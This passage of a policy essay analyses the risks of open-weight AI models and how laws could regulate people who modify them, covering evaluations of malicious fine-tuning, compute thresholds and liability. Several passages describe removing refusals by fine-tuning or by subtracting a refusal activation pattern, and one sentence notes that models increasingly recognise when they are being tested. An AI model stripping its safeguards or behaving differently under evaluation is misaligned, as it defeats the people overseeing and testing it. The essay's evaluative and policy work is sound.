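Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk in this case. They found that the risk from automated searches for software flaws was low, but they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not drastically shift the balance between attack and defence. They found a complete analysis in only one of the seven earlier misuse studies they examined, though they did not claim that the other six were wrong.

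Kapoor and colleagues' framework cannot settle whether to release a model, because it does not weigh benefits against risks and covers only dangers that people have already thought of. It also concerns release, whereas the right to modify depends on how much danger modification adds to a model already released. An analyst can adapt the framework to answer that question by comparing the modified model with the released one, and Kapoor and colleagues allow for different baselines. By that comparison, sexual images are the clearest case of added danger, because fine-tuning is what lets a general image model depict a chosen victim.

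### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends judging an open model by the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning, since the released version may behave much better. OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether an adversary could raise the model to the company's "High" level of danger in biology, chemistry or hacking, and whether its release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, a "High" model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

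In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) made and tested the modified versions, assuming an adversary with technical skill and a computing budget of more than a million dollars. Modification made a large difference to some of the biology results. The released model scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, while the modified model scored above the experts' baseline. The modified model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

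However, the modified model was not much better than existing models. It beat o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below "High", on only one of OpenAI's four internal biology tests, and by a single point. On four tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, it did about as well as o3 on average. It scored three to five points higher than R1, an open model from DeepSeek, when both could search the web.

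Modification added almost nothing to the model's hacking ability. The released model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and further training produced gains within the margin of error. No version could complete a simulated attack on a network without hints. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the model did not reach "High" in either field, and the company published it.

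Of the six steps, the study covers the threat and the evidence of marginal risk thoroughly, but has much less on existing defences or how society could adapt. Wallace and colleagues probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over rival open models, because they did not modify those models. But they also had fairly little training data, so they may have missed abilities that an attacker with more data could bring out. OpenAI was also assessing a product that it wanted to release.

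The study also shows that a weak filter may achieve nothing. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biological material in gpt-oss's training data, but the model's biology scores were about what Wallace and colleagues would have expected without the cut, judging by a similar OpenAI model trained without one. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues had removed nearly all the relevant documents they could identify.

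### What open models could do in 2026

Open models have improved greatly since gpt-oss, particularly at hacking. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months before it. On long simulated attacks against a company network, it got about as far as a model almost seven months older. Open models had trailed closed ones by six to ten months through most of 2025. A full attempt at the network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with those closed models.

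The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached similar results. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 was still far behind the best closed models, scoring 21% on a test of exploiting software flaws, against 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. A later joint test by the two institutes found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but also well behind the American leaders, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

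Both Chinese models helped with hacking without being modified. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of CAISI's ten tasks on exploiting software flaws, and Kimi K3 assisted with attacks without objecting. An attacker would therefore gain little by removing their refusals. Most of the hacking danger comes from releasing the models, and a ban on modification would leave that danger in place.

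How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the test. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 matched the cyber ability of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI, the research group that published the finding, puts the average lag in overall ability since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of eight to ten months on private tests but four to six on public ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, which may make open models look closer to the leaders than they are.

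It is harder to tell how much harm open models have done. In late October 2026, a wave of serious software flaws became public, which some called "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, saw it as the moment when the hacking risks of AI began to materialise. But he also thought the strain on emergency security teams suggested that the system was working, because more people were finding and repairing flaws. We cannot tell from the number of disclosures whether attackers or defenders found the flaws first, or whether they used open models. Still, the wave weakens the 2024 finding of low risk, which assumed a fairly stable balance between attack and defence.

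There is less public evidence on biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biological questions than American models did, but it measured whether the model would answer and in how much detail, not whether the answers were accurate. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that an evaluation by SaferAI, a non-profit, put GLM-5.2 a few months behind leading closed models on both hacking and biology, and that the model refused none of the tasks.

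In July 2025 OpenAI began treating its closed ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology, as a precaution. CAISI judged the overall ability of GLM-5.2, an open model, to be similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released five months after ChatGPT Agent. Open models may therefore have reached the level that OpenAI thought called for extra protection, but this is inferred from general ability, and only biology tests could confirm it.

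A hosted model's developer can also act on what such tests find. When SecureBio tested OpenAI's closed GPT-6.2 Astra before its November release, an early version with its outside filters switched off rarely refused questions about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The developer of an open model could make the same correction before release, but users could later undo it with further training.

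Tse and colleagues add that a comparison at release does not establish how much harm a model may eventually do, because later fine-tuning can weaken its protections and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. They recommend deciding in advance which changes should trigger a new evaluation.

### A toy calculation

The numbers below illustrate the effect of timing. The attack rates are invented, and only some of the gap lengths come from evidence.

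Suppose a new open model makes possible 0.02 extra serious attacks a month, or one every 50 months. Suppose also that the release adds danger only until someone else publishes an equally capable open model, because attackers could then use that one. If h is the number of extra attacks a month and G is the gap in months, the release adds

h × G

attacks. Modification is responsible for only some of these, because the released model may already help with the rest. The last column assumes that half of the attacks require a modified model.

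| Months until an equal open model appears | Attacks added by the release | Attacks added by modification |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 60 | 1.20 | 0.60 |

Which row applies depends on who publishes the model. If a leading closed company released the weights of its best model, open rivals might need four to ten months to catch up, judging by the lags measured since 2025. If the developer of the best open model released a slightly better one, rivals could catch up much sooner. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in mid-June 2026, and Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3, which is better at hacking, about six weeks later. The 60-month row represents an ability that no other open developer can reproduce for five years.

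Defenders can also end the danger by preparing for it. If that takes P months, the release adds h multiplied by G or P, whichever is smaller. For example, if companies can repair the relevant software flaws in three months, a release adds at most 0.06 attacks, however long the gap. This limit would not help much against a new pathogen, because Amodei expects a defence to take years, so G would usually be smaller than P.

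The calculation has a serious weakness because it considers each release separately. Suppose eight developers publish equally capable models, one every six weeks, and a ninth follows six weeks after the eighth. Each of the eight can correctly say that its release adds only 0.03 attacks, yet together they add 0.24 over the year. Wallace and colleagues warn of a worse case, in which each release is slightly more capable than the last and the models become dangerous without any single large step. They therefore want developers to consider a model's absolute danger as well as its marginal risk. The calculation also treats the gap between releases as fixed, although a release may shorten it by giving rivals a model to learn from.

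The gap also limits what a durable safeguard can achieve. If a developer filters dangerous virology out of its model and an equally capable unfiltered model appears six weeks later, the filter prevents at most 0.03 attacks, because attackers will switch to the other model. The filter also makes the model less useful to vaccine researchers for as long as they use it. If no equally capable unfiltered model appears for five years, the same filter could prevent up to 1.2 attacks.

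## Which rules on modified models the device right would reject

Most laws and bills on powerful AI models apply to the companies that train them, but they can also affect a hospital or hobbyist who modifies a model. A law's definitions may classify the modifier as a developer, or its rules may lead the original developer to lock its weights or keep them private. The five tests drawn from the device exceptions help to judge both effects: whether a restriction prevents harm to others, whether it targets harmful conduct, whether it covers a narrow class, whether it states who bears the burden of proof, and whether a milder measure would be enough. That these tests also apply to AI rules is an inference from the device cases.

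### When the EU treats a modifier as a provider

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission enforces this part of the Act and has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

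Engineers usually estimate training compute, C, from the number of weights, N, and the number of tokens in the training data, D:

C ≈ 6ND

Running one token through the model takes about two operations per weight, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold for a modifier is 2.1 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning the same model on 100 million tokens takes about 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶) = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is 50,000 times less than the threshold. LoRA would use somewhat less. To become a provider, the modifier would have to train the model on about 5 trillion tokens.

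A modifier who does not know how much compute was used to train the original model can use a threshold of a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the Act classes the original model as posing systemic risk. The lower threshold is nearly 800 times the compute needed for the fine-tuning in the example. The Commission expected few modifications to exceed the threshold for now.

Those who do cross it must document the modification, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the new training data. If the original model poses systemic risk, they must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

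Compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. Someone can remove a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of the threshold compute, and some methods need no further training. In these, the modifier finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and subtracts it from the weights. The person who published "Llama 2 Uncensored" would not become a provider under the threshold, but a university that trained a model on 5 trillion tokens of harmless text in neglected languages would.

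The threshold also rises with the original model's training compute. It is about 3.3 × 10²² operations for a model that took 10²³ to train, and a thousand times higher for one that took 10²⁶, although the larger model is probably more dangerous to alter. If four companies in turn each added 30% of the original compute, together they would have done more training than the original developer, but none of them would become a provider.

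These gaps matter less because the guideline only determines who has to document a model, not who may modify one. A company can also work out in advance whether it will cross the threshold. Other parts of the Act depend on how a system is used. Under Article 25, for example, a company that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one, such as certain kinds of medical tool, takes on a provider's duties however little computing power it used.

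The Act even rewards developers for allowing modification, by exempting them from some documentation duties if they publish weights under a free licence that lets people use, change and share the model. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, or licences that exclude companies with more than a certain number of users, as Meta's does for Llama. The device right gives little reason to reject the one-third guideline, though it would give good reason to reject a law that used the guideline's threshold to measure danger.

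### SB 1047 and the state laws that followed

In 2024 California's legislature tried to make developers responsible for versions of their models that other people had fine-tuned. Its bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers of these models would have had to take reasonable care to keep the models and their "derivatives" from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

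Under the bill, a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative of the original model unless the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. If it met both conditions, the copy counted as a new model and the fine-tuner became its developer. The fine-tuning in the example above would have needed about 700,000 times as much computation to meet the first condition. The original developer would therefore have remained responsible for nearly every modified copy of a covered model.

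Supporters of this arrangement argued that only the developer can act before release, when it can test how easily someone could fine-tune its model for harm. Opponents replied that an open-weight developer cannot supervise what strangers do later, so its only sure way to comply might be not to publish. Amendments removed one impossible demand by requiring a shutdown capability only for copies the developer controlled.

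Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, although smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether people used a model in a high-risk setting. His objections apply to any rule that uses compute as a proxy for danger.

Legislators in several states then shifted from liability towards transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). California's next law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators had weakened SB 53 after technology industry lobbying and given up safety and liability provisions.

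SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers who train models above it must publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law counts making a model available for others to modify as a release, so it covers open-weight models but doesn't forbid them. Google trained the Emory team's Gemma-3-12B on 12 trillion tokens, which took about 8.6 × 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold.

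Two of the definitions, which Counsel Stack reproduces, bear directly on modified models. One excludes from catastrophic risk any harm from information that people could get in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". Under this marginal-risk test, a developer can cite a library as the other source but not a rival's chatbot, so developers can't each excuse their own release by pointing to the others'.

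The other definition counts "unauthorized" modification of a model's weights as a critical safety incident if it results in death or injury. Whether a modification is unauthorised could depend on the licence. The MIT licence permits people to remove a model's refusals and Meta's terms forbid it, so a resulting death might count as an incident if the model was Llama but not if it was MIT-licensed, even though the danger was the same. Requiring actual harm at least keeps the clause narrow. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a 2026 federal discussion draft omitted that requirement. Combined with California's wording on modification, the omission could make every uncensored version of Llama on the internet a reportable incident.

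New York and Illinois (SB 315, 2026) have also passed frontier-AI laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says the laws of all three states deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These duties give a hospital no reason to stop fine-tuning Gemma. They fit open weights imperfectly, because a developer cannot report incidents it never hears about. We should therefore expect less from incident reports on open models, but this doesn't justify restricting the people who modify them.

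### Three federal bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills on frontier AI before Congress as of early December 2026. All three would leave stronger state laws in place, create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

**The SAFE AI Act** is a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, and most other measures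 after 18 months.

**The MONITOR Act**, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, according to Targeted News Service, would set up a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations, not government staff, would test the models.

**The FRONTIER Act** is the least prescriptive of the three. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version also relies on independent organisations, but has no binding federal safety standards. Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced an earlier version in July. According to PolicyRisk, its penalties for violating an emergency order were up to $10 million a day, with up to ten years in prison if the violation was wilful.

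Requiring approval before release would affect open weights more than hosted models, because nobody can recall published weights. A daily fine for failing to withdraw them would punish the developer for not doing the impossible. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), an announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, stresses "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The Secretary's ordinary power to block a release matters more to an open-weight developer, because an emergency order would usually come too late.

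The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, also shows how a definition can unintentionally cover people who modify models. It defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, counting "the original training run" and any fine-tuning or "other substantial modification the developer applies" to an earlier model. It defines a frontier developer as whoever trained such a model.

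Suppose a company publishes a model that took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and a hospital fine-tunes it with another 4.2 × 10¹⁹. On one reading, the hospital's total includes the original training run, which puts it above the threshold and makes the hospital a frontier developer. On the other, "the developer" must have done the counted work itself, so the hospital is far below the threshold. The second reading makes more sense, since the first would give a hospital the duties of an AI laboratory for adding less than a millionth of the compute. But the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) leaves out the words "the developer applies", which makes the first reading easier to reach. SB 53 counts fine-tuning in much the same way.

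A revenue threshold would not reliably protect modifiers, because it would not distinguish AI laboratories from large organisations that use their models. The discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act applied only to developers with revenue above $50 million, as FPF notes, but the July definition of a frontier developer dropped that condition. Many hospitals earn far more than $50 million, and the largest hospital systems also exceed California's $500 million threshold. Legislators could protect modifiers better by copying the EU's approach and counting a fine-tuned version as a new model only if the modifier's own training passes a minimum.

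The SAFE draft would hold developers responsible for what "their" models do, which could include versions someone else has fine-tuned. Buytaert's rule that responsibility follows control would limit the developer's liability to faults already in the model it released.

The main provisions of the three bills, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, govern what developers do before release. A person who holds the weights of an approved model could still change them. These provisions therefore do not support the charge, which critics of safety rules sometimes make, that testing before release amounts to a ban. Masnick, for example, headlined his July article on Anthropic's proposal with the claim that the company wanted to ban everything that makes open models good. His claim would be closer to the truth if regulators refused approval to any model whose safeguards people can remove, because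 current methods cannot prevent people from removing them.

Other critics think some proposals are too weak. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating. The bill would require the Commerce Department to petition a federal court to block a release, and the court would have to consider the harm that blocking it would do to the developer, its users and the public. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who objects that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm from allowing the release. The objection is especially strong for open weights, because a court cannot undo a mistaken release.

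A draft statute by Dean W. Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, would divide authority over AI differently, giving developers one national set of duties and letting states keep their authority over how people use and deploy AI. This would suit the right to modify fairly well, since a state could punish someone who used a modified model for fraud without setting rules for how developers train or release models. It would leave the hardest problem, a model too dangerous to publish at all, to the national rules.

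### Export controls on weights

Export law regulates the transfer of technology to other countries and to foreigners. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, again using a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It exempted published weights, as US export rules generally do for published technology. In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime.

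Oddly, the exemption meant that a company that had privately fine-tuned a model above the threshold might have needed a licence to send the weights to a partner in Brazil, but not to publish them worldwide. The reason for the exemption was that controls can keep the best models from rival armies while the weights are unpublished, but are useless once anyone can download them.

Legislators could not easily extend such controls to open weights, because posting weights for public download exports them to every country. Requiring a licence would therefore mean requiring permission to publish. The requirement would not stop anyone from modifying a model at home, but an American would also need permission to share the modified version online.

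### The First Amendment argument

American courts call a requirement to get a licence before publishing something a prior restraint, and the First Amendment makes prior restraints very hard to justify. Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects model weights. The closest precedents come from disputes in the 1990s over a government rule that required a licence to export encryption source code.

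In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that this licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint on a mathematician who wanted to publish his code. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new decision. The Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting a program that defeated DVD encryption. It accepted that code is speech but reasoned that the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed.

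Weights fit the reasoning in *Corley* better than the reasoning in *Junger*. A programmer can read source code and learn a method from it, but nobody can read billions of numbers that way. Researchers do study weights to learn how models work, though, and publishing the weights is the only way to let everyone do so. People also have a right to publish information they did not create, so the copyright argument that no human wrote the numbers does not settle whether publishing them is protected.

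If a court treated publishing weights as protected speech, the details of the licensing system would matter, because *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Supreme Court case about film censorship, requires a quick decision, prompt review by a court and a burden of proof that rests on the censor. The MONITOR Act's requirement of approval before release would face the most serious challenge. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Senate negotiators were discussing a power to block releases, and companies could contest a block in federal court, which would help with judicial review. Anthropic's draft would probably be the easiest to defend because it makes the government go to court and prove its case, though these are the features safety advocates dislike most.

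The government could also reply that courts accept some restrictions on speech to prevent grave harm, and that preventing help with a biological weapon is a much better reason for a restriction than preventing the copying of films. That reply is strong for a rule limited to models that tests have shown to be dangerous, but much weaker for a rule that covers every model above a certain size.

The ownership argument mainly supports modifying a model privately. The First Amendment most clearly protects someone who publishes a modified model, and less clearly protects a hospital that keeps its version private. Supporters of the right to modify therefore need both arguments, or a statute that covers both private modification and publication.

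### A ban on modification

A general ban on changing open weights would contradict the device right most directly, because it would forbid harmless changes along with dangerous ones.

Defenders of a ban can say that it lets prosecutors act when they find a modified model, whereas by the time anyone detects a harmful use, the harm may have happened. They can add that a ban would reach hosting sites, and that removing refusals made a large difference to gpt-oss's answers about biological threats.

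These are good arguments for a narrower offence, such as intentionally removing safeguards against biological weapons from a model that tests have shown can help make them. That offence would not cover ordinary fine-tuning or accidental damage to a model's refusals. It could include an exception for safety researchers, who have to remove safeguards to test how well they work. The additional conduct that a general ban would cover is mostly harmless.

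### A duty to make weights unmodifiable

A law can also restrict modification indirectly, by requiring developers to keep control of their models. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu (*REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). This is a reasonable requirement for a hosted model, and recent incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic show why legislators want it.

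For published weights, a developer could comply only if each copy needed a signal from the developer's server to run. Anyone able to edit the file or the program that runs it could remove that check, so the developer would also have to prevent editing, as a locked bootloader does on a device. Nobody knows how to build a lasting lock of this kind for AI, so applying the duty to copies outside the developer's control would in practice stop the release of covered models. SB 1047's sponsors had a simple remedy, which was to limit the duty to copies that the developer controls.

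The duty of care that Senate negotiators have discussed could have the same effect. Stan reports that it would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A court or regulator might decide that a model anyone can fine-tune for harm does not meet that standard.

The safety case for a built-in restriction is stronger than the case for a ban, because a technical safeguard also works on people who ignore the law. A coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) argues more broadly that government, not AI companies, should set binding safety standards. A standard could require developers to keep specified knowledge about weapons out of a model, as far as current methods allow, and to test whether fine-tuning can restore it. Like Linksys's fixed radio limits, such a standard would leave people free to make other changes.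 The device right would reject a requirement that the weights be impossible to change, as it would reject TP-Link's lock on the whole router.

### Liability that discourages release

Making developers pay for the harm their models cause does not formally limit anyone's freedom to modify them. Trahan has proposed a separate CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*), and the SAFE draft has its own liability rules. But if a developer had to pay for the harm caused by every modified copy, it might stop publishing weights.

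Open-weight developers would be the first to stop. Suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a $2 billion judgment, an expected cost of $2 million. A company that sells access to a hosted model can spread that cost over its customers, watch for misuse and use that monitoring to help it get insurance. An open-weight developer has no customers to charge and can't see what people do with the model. People who want to modify a model might then turn to Chinese ones, whose developers would be harder for American plaintiffs to sue. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) says Chinese laboratories are already the global default for open weights, and proposes a legal safe harbour for open-weight models.

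The argument for liability is that someone has to bear the loss from a foreseeable misuse. Without liability, the victims bear it even though it resulted from the developer's decision, and the developer has less reason to test its model or filter its training data. Unlike a compute threshold, liability also depends on how dangerous a model is, since a harmless model produces no lawsuits.

Courts have dealt with this problem in product liability cases about machines whose owners altered or removed the safety guards. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a worker injured his hand by reaching through a hole that the buyer of a plastic-moulding machine had cut in its safety gate. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not responsible for a substantial alteration that made a safe product unsafe. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a case about a meat grinder missing its guard, the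 same court held that a manufacturer can still be liable for failing to warn of dangers from a modification it could foresee.

No source cited here applies these cases to weights, but together they suggest a workable rule. A developer would not be liable merely because someone removed its model's refusals. It would be liable if it released the model without testing for a danger that fine-tuning could foreseeably expose, or if it hid its test results. The comparison is imperfect because a warning that protects a worker would not stop an attacker, and no payment could make up for a mass killing.

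### The rules compared

"Yes" in the table means the rule passes the test. Rules on release only partly pass the conduct test. Publishing a dangerous model is itself a harmful act, but these rules also delay or burden safe releases. The last three rows describe possible rules in their broadest form.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What triggers it | Harm to others | Conduct | Narrow class | Who bears the burden | No milder measure |
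|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU one-third guideline | Modifier | Modification uses over a third of the original compute | Partly | No | Yes | Modifier | Yes |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Original developer; very large fine-tuners | Use or release of a model above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Yes | Partly | Yes | Developer | Disputed |
| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations | Release or a serious incident | Yes | Partly | Yes | State, for violations | Yes |
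| SAFE AI Act draft | Developer | Internal use or release | Yes | Partly | Yes | Developer | Disputed |
| MONITOR Act | Developer | Release of an advanced model | Yes | Partly | Yes | Developer | Disputed |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, perhaps some modifiers | Training above the threshold; emergency orders | Yes | Partly | Unclear | Government, for emergency orders | Disputed |
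| 2025 export rule (abandoned) | Exporter of unpublished weights | Transfer abroad | Yes | No | Yes | Exporter | Disputed |
| Ban on modification | Modifier | Any change to the weights | Partly | No | No | Modifier | No |
| Duty to make weights unmodifiable | Original developer | Release of weights | Yes | No | No | Developer | No |
| Liability for every modified copy | Original developer | Harm from any later version | Yes | No | No | Victim | No |
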